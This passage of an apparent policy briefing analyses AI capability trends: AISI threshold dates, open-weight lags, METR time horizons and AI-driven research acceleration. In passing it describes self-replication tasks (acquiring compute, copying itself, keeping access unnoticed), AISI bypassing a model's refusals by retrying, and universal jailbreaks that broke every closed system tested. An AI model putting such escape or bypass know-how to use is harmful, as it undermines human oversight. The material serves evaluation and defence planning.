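
| Skill tested | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
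| Cyber tasks for people with over 10 years' experience | none completed | first model to complete any, 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | below the PhD baseline, 2022 | baseline passed, early 2024 |
| Advice on failed lab experiments | below experts | experts passed, mid-2024 |
| The same, working from images | below experts | experts passed, mid-2025 |
| Software tasks that take people over an hour | under 5% success, late 2023 | over 40%, mid-2025 |
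| 11 self-replication tasks | under 5% success, early 2023 | over 60%, summer 2025 |

The biology result is the clearest crossing in the table because the threshold is the PhD experts' score, which does not depend on how models scored. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than that baseline in relative terms, getting about 61% of the marks against the experts' 38%.

The rise from 9% to 50% on apprentice-level tasks is a change in score between two dates. It would count as a threshold crossing only if someone had chosen 50% as the threshold beforehand, because anyone who picks a round number after seeing the results can easily find a crossing.

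Completing "any" expert-level task is a very low bar. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and the evaluator gives it 10 attempts at each of eight expert tasks. If the attempts are independent, the model has a 55% chance of completing at least one task. The 2025 date marks when expert-level success became possible, and reliable success would come later.

Self-replication means a model copies itself onto other computers. AISI's 11 tasks are simplified pieces of that process, and two models scored above 60% on them. The strongest models did better at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves and keeping their access. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four about 13% of the time.

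Crossing dates can be too early or too late. The step line keeps the highest of many noisy scores, so a lucky run can date a crossing too early, and later scores cannot lower the line. Dates can also be too late because AISI did not always build the best possible scaffold for each model. When it spent two weeks improving one for its cyber tasks, a leading model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With similar effort, an earlier model might have crossed a threshold first.

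AISI also dates each result by the model's original release, even where it tested a later checkpoint. For some models released before 2025, this makes the early scores higher than they would have been on release day, so progress since then looks slower than it was. AISI acknowledges this, and the errors are a good reason to give crossing dates by half-year rather than by month.

In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI wrote that it aimed to publish regular editions. In October 2026, its home page still linked to the first edition, and it had published newer results as separate posts. The first edition's dates for when models crossed thresholds are still usable, but its finding that models struggled with realistic multi-step cyberattacks was outdated about four months later, when Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones.

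### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies also announce when their models reach certain capability levels, because their safety policies require safeguards at those levels. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability at launch. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, "Critical". The two announcements were about seven months apart, but that gap may not be a reliable measure of the rate of progress.

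OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes the "High" classification as a precaution, so it does not establish that the model had reached that level. If the model fell short, a later one crossed the threshold and the true interval between "High" and "Critical" is shorter than seven months. The interval is longer if an earlier model crossed the threshold without OpenAI noticing. Even with exact dates, the interval could not be converted into a speed or compared with another company's, because nobody has measured how far apart the two levels are.

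Company announcements are still useful to officials because they show which safeguards the company says it now applies and roughly what it fears the model could do. But they are much weaker evidence of a trend than one evaluator's results for different models on the same set of tasks.

### Measuring how far behind other models are

A lag is the time between one model's reaching a level and another group of models' matching it. AISI calculated lags for open models, which anyone can download and run. (The *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls them "open-source", while AISI's later work uses "open-weight", which means that the trained parameters are public even if the code and training data are not.)

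AISI took the score of a closed model that was at the frontier when it came out, found the first open model to match or beat that score, and counted the months between the two releases. The lag was about four months on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. This version of the index combined eight benchmarks in areas such as maths, coding and reasoning. On METR's time-horizon tasks, the lag was eight months, which AISI describes as an upper bound.

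AISI suggests that developers behind the frontier may put more effort into doing well on popular benchmarks, or that open models may be especially weak at long, multi-step tasks, and either could explain the difference. Either way, an official worried about autonomous cyberattacks should probably give more weight to the longer lag, because such attacks are more like METR's tasks than exam questions.

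This way of counting has a problem with recent closed models that no open model has matched yet. They have no lag to include in the average, and they are often the ones that take longest to match. Here is an invented example with four closed models:

| Closed model (invented) | Released | First matched by an open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January, year 1 | May, year 1 | 4 months |
| B | March, year 1 | March, year 2 | 12 months |
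| C | January, year 2 | May, year 2 | 4 months |
| D | March, year 2 | March, year 3 | 12 months |

The true average lag is eight months in both years. But an evaluator calculating it in June of year 2 cannot know when an open model will match D. Leaving D out lowers the overall average to 6.7 months. Worse, it lowers the year 2 average to four months while year 1 stays at eight, so the gap seems to have halved when it hasn't changed.

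Counting D's three unmatched months so far as its lag would not help, because it would lower the average even further, to 5.75 months. The evaluator could wait until D is a year old before comparing the two years, or report D separately as "unmatched after three months". AISI's chart for the Artificial Analysis index similarly marks the closed models that no open model had matched by the third quarter of 2025, which an official would not learn about from hearing only "four to eight months".

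In July 2026, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI worked backwards from recent open models to find earlier closed models that performed about as well. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on 70 short cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

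The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test and is not a margin of error. AISI trusts the four-month result more because it comes from short tasks, and AISI had many more of those than simulated networks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models, which would make the true lag a little shorter. The narrowing since 2025 is plausible, but the 2026 figure is based on just two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

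Counting back from open models avoids the problem of unmatched models, because there is nearly always an older closed model at the same level. But it measures only the age of the capabilities that open models have now, so the newest closed models do not affect the result. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 was well short of them. A four-month lag behind February's models does not mean that open models would match April's by August, and AISI explicitly warns against that reading.

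### One model, six lags

US officials mostly want to know how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. This differs from how far open models are behind closed ones, although both comparisons currently involve many of the same models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, is an open-weight American model, so it belongs to the trailing group when comparing open and closed models but to the leading group when comparing China and the US.

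The US government gets its estimates mainly from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind the frontier.

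CAISI estimates model ability and task difficulty together, as Epoch AI does for its index. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, close to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of completing a task by ten, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 would be expected to complete it about 93% of the time.

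Other estimates for the same model vary by a factor of four:

| Basis of the comparison | Estimated lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, as read by CAISI | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own statement | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones | over 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months |

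The figure for the Artificial Analysis index comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb's personal web page, which tracks the gap for hundreds of open models. DeepSeek's own statement is from its technical paper, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. One possible reason for the smaller gap on GPQA-Diamond is that developers tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. Another is that GPQA-Diamond is nearly saturated. When several generations of models all score above 90%, a model two generations behind can look almost level with the newest.

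CAISI's figure deserves the most weight as a measure of general capability because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which DeepSeek did not have to do. For a decision about cyber defence, AISI's narrower tests are more relevant. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also gives different lags for different skills. It found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months, but matched Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of about four months. AISI had also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's own short cyber tasks.

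Estimates of the lag between countries also go out of date. Axios reported on 17 July 2026, in *China just erased America's AI lead*, that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead. Then the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which briefly ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-September it was ninth, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026).

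AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber skills within a week of its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months, but its results show how much the lag depends on the chosen threshold. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a multi-step test, in 1 of 10 attempts. If the threshold is a single completion, Kimi K3 arrived 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the test. If the threshold is the average number of steps completed, the lag is about five months, because Kimi K3's average of 17 was just above Opus 4.6's 16. Kimi K3 had not reached the 28.5 steps that the best American models averaged. In a separate test of 41 tasks, it never ran arbitrary code on a target, while the leading models did so in 20 tasks on average.

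Later estimates for 2026 also vary. Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 that gave a gap of six to seven months. The same article cites a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models and suggests that the gap could grow to nine. These estimates compare different models on different tests, so they are poor evidence that the lag doubled in the autumn.

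### The lag as time to prepare

Officials can use a lag more directly than a doubling time because it is already in calendar months. Nobody has to convert it into growth or explain what a four-hour task is. A two-month error in the lag puts the plan off by two months, whereas the effect of a small error in a doubling time grows every year.

AISI intends these estimates to be used for defence. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know about or expect a capability and when malicious actors can make practical use of it. In that time, software companies can fix vulnerabilities and governments can tighten rules. The open-weight lag is a rough estimate of the buffer, because once a capable model's weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove its refusals with few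 resources. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model occasionally refused a cyber task, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Suppose a hospital system needs 12 months to replace its vulnerable computers. With a lag of four to seven months, it would have to start five to eight months before a closed model first showed the dangerous capability. Legislation can also be too slow if it starts only after the first demonstration. The EU needed eight months to amend the AI Act, which is longer than the upper end of AISI's range for cyber.

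The buffer can be shorter than the lag, because attackers may not have to wait for an open model. AISI has broken the safeguards of every closed system it has tested, using universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request. For requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, one system took AISI's experts 10 minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. That much work would stop most casual users but not a well-resourced group.

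The delay before real attacks can also be longer, since a capability shown in a simulated network does not immediately become a successful attack. The simulated network, The Last Ones, had no security team and no penalty for setting off alarms. But cost is unlikely to hold attackers back for long. AISI estimates that a full attempt at the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with either of the Claude models they resembled.

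Governments can also change the lag themselves, so projecting it forward is risky. Tom's Hardware attributes the possible widening in late 2026 partly to tighter American controls on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and to better protection against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A planner who assumes a nine-month buffer is therefore assuming that these measures will stay in place and keep working.

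The national lag has a second use in Washington, as a limit on how far American companies could slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. On that view, a measured lag would set the maximum length of a slowdown, although it is hard to agree on how much of the lead to keep in reserve. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, and none had a clear answer.

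## Whether growth on tests matches change in real work

Doubling times, crossing dates and lags all come from tests. Officials usually care about tests only as a guide to something else, such as how much of its research an AI company can hand over to its own models. Critics have argued since 2025 that METR's chart is a poor guide to real work, but they often conflate whether tests overstate what models can do at a given date (the level) with whether tests misstate how fast that ability grows (the rate).

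Suppose the time horizon on a test suite starts at one hour and doubles every four months, while the horizon in real work starts at a tenth of that. The gap may stay tenfold, or it may grow:

| | Test horizon | Real work, gap stays tenfold | Real work, gap doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| After 12 months | 8 hours | 48 minutes | 24 minutes |
| After 24 months | 64 hours | 6.4 hours | 1.6 hours |
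| Doubling time | 4 months | 4 months | 6 months |

With a constant gap, real work follows the test curve about 13 months late, and the delay never changes. With a growing gap, real work reaches one hour 20 months after the tests did and eight hours 26 months after. The doubling times are related by a simple formula:

1/*d*(real work) = 1/*d*(tests) − 1/*d*(gap)

In the last column, test results double every four months and the gap doubles every twelve, so performance on real work doubles every six months (1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6). If the gap also doubled every four months, real work would not improve at all, however steep the chart looked.

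To show that the trend is wrong, a critic needs evidence that tests overstate newer models' abilities more than older models'. Evidence that tests overstate models' abilities in general is not enough.

### Artificial tasks and a small group of testers

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* starts from limitations that METR's researchers listed themselves. Software scores every task, so no task can depend much on a value judgement. The model never has to work with or against other agents, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues used such differences between the tasks and real work to define 16 "messiness" factors. On the messier half of the tasks they rated, none of the models they tested succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result.

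This is a fair point about the level of capability. But Kwa and colleagues also found that models were not obviously improving more slowly on the messier half of the tasks than on the tidier half. This is limited evidence against a growing gap between test results and real work, because software scored the messier tasks too.

Witkin's other main complaint is about the people METR timed. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin calculates that each task in the main set had only about three successful attempts. He also argues that hourly pay rewarded slow work. However, the fastest person to complete a task earned a bonus equal to the full hourly rate times the average time people spent on it. On a task averaging four hours at $50 an hour, taking an extra hour would earn someone $50 more but risk a $200 bonus. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI suggests that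 the pay scheme instead encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early. As with other timing errors, either bias would affect the doubling time only if it were stronger for long tasks than for short ones.

Contamination is more of a threat to the growth rate. Witkin notes that about a third of the tasks in the collection METR mostly drew on have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. If newer models have seen more of these solutions than older ones, the chart overstates how fast capability is growing. METR checked Claude Opus 4.6 without the public tasks, but a check on one model can't show whether the trend is affected. Refitting the whole trend on private tasks would be a better test.

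### Other kinds of work

Epoch AI's essay discusses why people still write emails that take ten minutes if models can do hour-long tasks. One reason is that a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do, varies enormously with the kind of task. By a rough conversion, a horizon measured on chess would have reached hours or days in the early 1990s, when computers could do hardly any office work. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that typically take people about two minutes each, the best models in 2025 scored just over 40%, compared with about 73% for people.

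Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, gives similar figures in METR's January 2026 note on the chart's limits. Horizons for maths are fairly close to those for software, but those for computer tasks that rely on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings. If computer use improved as fast as software work, doubling every four months, it would be a little over two years behind. But the rates may not match, as chess shows, and a low level does not imply slow growth. When Epoch AI published its essay, it expected models to nearly saturate OSWorld by the end of 2025.

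To answer an email about a job, a model needs to know whether its user wants the job and when the user is free. Real tasks depend on this kind of context, but METR's tasks are self-contained, so a model with a longer horizon on them would still lack the information. Epoch AI concludes that METR found good evidence of exponential growth on the kinds of task that software benchmarks capture, and that the doubling time deserves more attention than the current horizon. A labour ministry would need separate evidence for most occupations. By some measures, only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software tasks are a small share of those.

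Human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty even within software. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 critique, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis praised the care METR took over its tasks but called the premise of the chart flawed. Among other things, they found it strange to rate a task's difficulty by how long it takes an expert. Kwa's note reports that OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found that a job's price, which should reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa writes that he still does not know why.

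### Reliability

Marcus returned to the chart in May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objects that a 50% success rate does not address reliability at all, which he regards as the key problem with generative AI. He adds that METR's tasks would still leave models plenty of room to improve if the chart required 80% or 95% success.

The usual reply is that the 80% horizon grows at about the same rate from a lower level, and Marcus grants that the 80% chart has the same general shape. But this reply is weaker than it sounds because the 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent estimates. As Kwa points out, the same two-parameter curve produces both. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve can flatten and its 80% horizon can fall.

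There is no trend to report at higher success rates. Kwa says some work needs success rates of 98% or more before it is worth automating, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. If 2% of those tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

How much this matters depends on who is using the model. A hospital cannot rely on software that is right half the time, but an attacker might, because they may lose little when an attempt fails. With a 50% chance of success on each try, five independent tries give a 97% chance of at least one success. In practice, retries help less than that, since models tend to either always pass a given task or always fail it. Still, the 50% chart is more relevant to an official concerned with misuse than to one buying software for a public service.

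### What one of the chart's authors stands by

Kwa concedes much of this criticism in his note. He gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also rejects the idea that a horizon of a given number of hours means people can delegate all shorter tasks to a model.

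His most useful warning for anyone estimating effects on employment or research is that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A better model may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated, so each one takes a person longer to sort out. To estimate a speed-up from a horizon, a researcher would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves. That requires much richer data, such as screen recordings, than a list of passes and failures.

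Kwa stands by the long-run trend for software and research tasks, in which the time horizon doubles every six to seven months. The longest tasks in METR's data are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so a twofold error in one model's horizon has little effect on the slope. He is more cautious about the acceleration in 2025, because his colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out that the shortage of human timings for long tasks could distort the recent rate. An official who wants a figure that an author of the chart firmly defends should use six to seven months and say that it describes software and research tests.

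### Tasks that software cannot score

The way companies now train models gives good reason to suspect a growing gap between test results and real work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. This is easiest when software can check the answer, so the training has improved coding and maths most. Kwa notes that anything software can grade can also become a training exercise, which makes it hard for METR to build gradable tasks that do not overstate real performance. As companies do more of this training, progress on checkable tasks could outpace progress on other tasks.

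In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues try to find out whether growth on tests matches change in real work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete checkable tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of such tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

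Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show a large gap at one date, but not whether it is growing. A score of zero is equally consistent with no progress and with fast progress that has not yet produced anything useful. METR could estimate the rate of progress by giving the same assignments to later models and grading the designs on a scale, so that a better design would count as an improvement even if it was still not useful.

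### Records from OpenAI and Google

Company records avoid some of these problems because they cover jobs that researchers actually gave to AI agents. In its November 2026 update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

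Success varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

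In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that METR's chart misleads about both the length of tasks AI can complete and how fast that length is growing. He puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He estimates from scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index that current models' 80% horizons on METR's tasks would be 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

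Part of that gap probably comes from different ways of measuring how long tasks take people. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist, the 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. The 33-fold figure also depends on converting index scores into horizons, which adds some error.

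Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon in real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Google published data for only one period, so this claim depends on OpenAI's data alone. Four months is also a short time to measure growth, since a horizon with a four-month doubling time should have doubled only once.

The choice of success rate turns out to matter a great deal here. The four figures in OpenAI's table are just enough to fit METR's logistic curve for March and October, taking the middle of each band as 2.8 and 5.7 hours. This is a crude calculation, and neither OpenAI nor Naam makes it:

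| Horizon in OpenAI's real work | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

So the same records can support both "doubling every five months" and "hardly growing". The 50% figure is safer because it lies closer to the task lengths that OpenAI reported. If agents had succeeded at 34% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the doubling time at 80% would fall from 19 months to about 10, while the one at 50% would stay at about five. Naam had monthly data, so his result may be more reliable than this one. But his 80% figures don't show that progress in real work has stalled.

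The mix of tasks also changes over time. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers learn which jobs agents do well, success rates rise even if the models do not improve, but the rates understate progress if researchers become more ambitious. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, on data published in September, describes researchers assigning more complex and longer-running tasks, which suggests that greater ambition played at least some part. METR's suite of tasks is fixed, so it does not have this problem, though it has other faults.

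### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. For the assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews.

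METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range reflects METR's judgement of all the evidence, although the newsletter writer thezvi calls it a confidence interval. The statistical interval, 1.5 to 2.8, applies only to the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's internal index.

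That index is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's, and outsiders know little about it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the two differ, but guesses that Anthropic's includes more coding and more tasks in which a model acts over many steps. METR says the index's focus on checkable tasks could make the acceleration look too large, but also that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

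The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the rate of progress had not changed. That argument is much harder to make when the unreleased models are counted. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

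METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. That share is very uncertain, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI speeding up the development of its successors.) Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

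In informal polls, staff gave much higher estimates, saying they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and because one person's speed does not translate directly into company-wide progress.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez says that Anthropic plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then, and that in August it did not believe its models had reached that point. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made research 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold of 2. METR's range is 1.3 to 3, so the true figure could easily be on either side. METR's Ajeya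 Cotra thinks the report shows that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold.

### How far the findings conflict

Naam's analysis and METR's report contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Naam looks at the length of real jobs that agents complete at OpenAI. METR compares recent growth in test scores at Anthropic with earlier growth. Test scores at one company can rise twice as fast as before while agents at another still fail most half-day jobs. Both reports describe people as central to the research. METR's interviewees said AI mainly assists researchers and does not yet replace them.

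OpenAI's test scores allow a closer comparison. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, puts progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, far short of the doubling METR reports at Anthropic, although the indexes and periods differ.

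Naam also gives a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 16.4 points a year, the horizon on tests would double about every 3.7 months, compared with roughly five months for the 50% horizon in OpenAI's real work. If both numbers were right, the gap between tests and work would double about every 14 months. That would support Naam's view that the gap is growing, but much more slowly than his 80% figures imply. Because the calculation mixes 80% and 50% success rates and covers only seven months at one company, the result is too weak to use in a briefing, but it is a reason to collect better data.

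Showing a genuine conflict between test scores and real work would require measuring both at the same company. If Anthropic's test scores kept rising twice as fast while its agents' success on a fixed set of real jobs hardly changed, the tests would clearly be overstating the rate of improvement in real work.

### Checking a claim when the evidence is secret

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks METR worries about. That is a serious reason, but METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

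An official can still find out how much of a conclusion depends on hidden evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic let it disclose this, and its report includes a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that nobody redacted anything important to its conclusions except where the text says so. An official can check far more of the earlier report.

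It also helps to know whether the reviewer compared a company's public statements with its private ones. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR made this comparison for Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. An official should be wary of relying on the company's summary.

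The same questions apply to the reviewer's independence and access. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. Anthropic declined a few of METR's requests for data.

Once Anthropic releases the models behind the estimate, AISI or Epoch AI can test some of the secret evidence by scoring those models. If progress ran 1.9 times as fast for a year, the newest model should be about 11 months ahead of the old trend. A lead of that size would confirm that progress on tests accelerated, but it would not show the cause or the effect on real work.

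To measure change in real work, an official could ask companies to keep a sample of the jobs their staff delegate to AI today and give the same jobs to each new model. People who do not know which model did the work should score the results. Reusing the same jobs would remove the effect of a changing mix of tasks, and a company could publish the success rates without revealing its methods. OpenAI already says the law should require AI companies to track and report signs that AI is speeding up AI research. If a company refuses, legislators may have stronger powers. thezvi backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the unredacted report.

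## When a measured rate is used to predict the future

A doubling time summarises test results from models that already exist. To predict what next year's models will do, a forecaster has to assume that the rate will hold or that it will change in a particular way, and those results cannot show which assumption is correct.

### From half an hour to a month

In early 2025, the US government invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), dated 15 March, previewed results Kwa and colleagues were about to publish. METR reported that AI systems' time horizon had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes. If that trend continued, METR wrote, it would take no more than five years for AI to match or outperform human experts on tasks that take a month.

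A working month has about 167 hours, or 334 half-hours. Since log₂ 334 ≈ 8.4, the horizon has to double about 8.4 times to grow from half an hour to a month. At seven months per doubling, that would take 59 months, until February 2030, which is just within METR's five years. At four months per doubling, it would take 34 months, until January 2028.

An official could not have reproduced this from the passage, which gives the growth but no doubling time. Exactly 100-fold growth in five years is 6.6 doublings, or one every nine months. At that rate, month-long tasks would be more than six years away. The real growth was several times larger, because going from, say, five seconds to 30 minutes is a 360-fold increase.

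METR also claimed more in the letter than in the study, because the passage in the letter leaves out two restrictions. Kwa and colleagues made their forecast conditional on the results carrying over to real software work, and limited it to "many software tasks". The comparison with experts is easier to defend than it looks, since the people METR timed also failed about half their attempts at all but the shortest tasks. But the horizon at 80% reliability is four to six times shorter than at 50%. For an official who needs 80%, that adds 14 to 18 months at the seven-month rate and moves the date into 2031.

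Many readers took the forecast to mean that AI could replace most workers within five years. The essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* disputes that interpretation. It points to Wright's law, under which the cost of a product falls at a steady rate as production grows, but the rate differs between products. AI might likewise improve at different rates in different kinds of work.

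There is some evidence that it does. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries), list METR's 2025 estimates for several kinds of task. The last column below extends each trend to a working month:

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
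| Science questions | 12 hours | 2.5 months | 9 months |
| Software engineering | 2.3 hours | 7 months | 3.6 years |
| Using a computer by sight | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 4.1 years |
| Driving a car | 1.6 hours | 20 months | 11 years |

The extrapolation in the first row is meaningless because nobody sets science questions that take a month to answer. The estimates outside software also use less data than those for software. Still, a forecast of "month-long tasks" could be off by a decade if it does not name the kind of task.

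Even within software, extrapolating to month-long jobs goes beyond METR's data, because those jobs are longer than anything METR had tested and probably messier. On METR's 16-point messiness scale, the tasks in its two main sets averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

So far, measured horizons have grown faster than METR's letter implied. Going from half an hour to 16 hours takes five doublings, which at seven months each would have taken until February 2028. METR's chart showed a model at "at least 16 hours" in May 2026. Half an hour was a cautious starting point, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's later suite. But starting from an hour still puts the expected date at July 2027.

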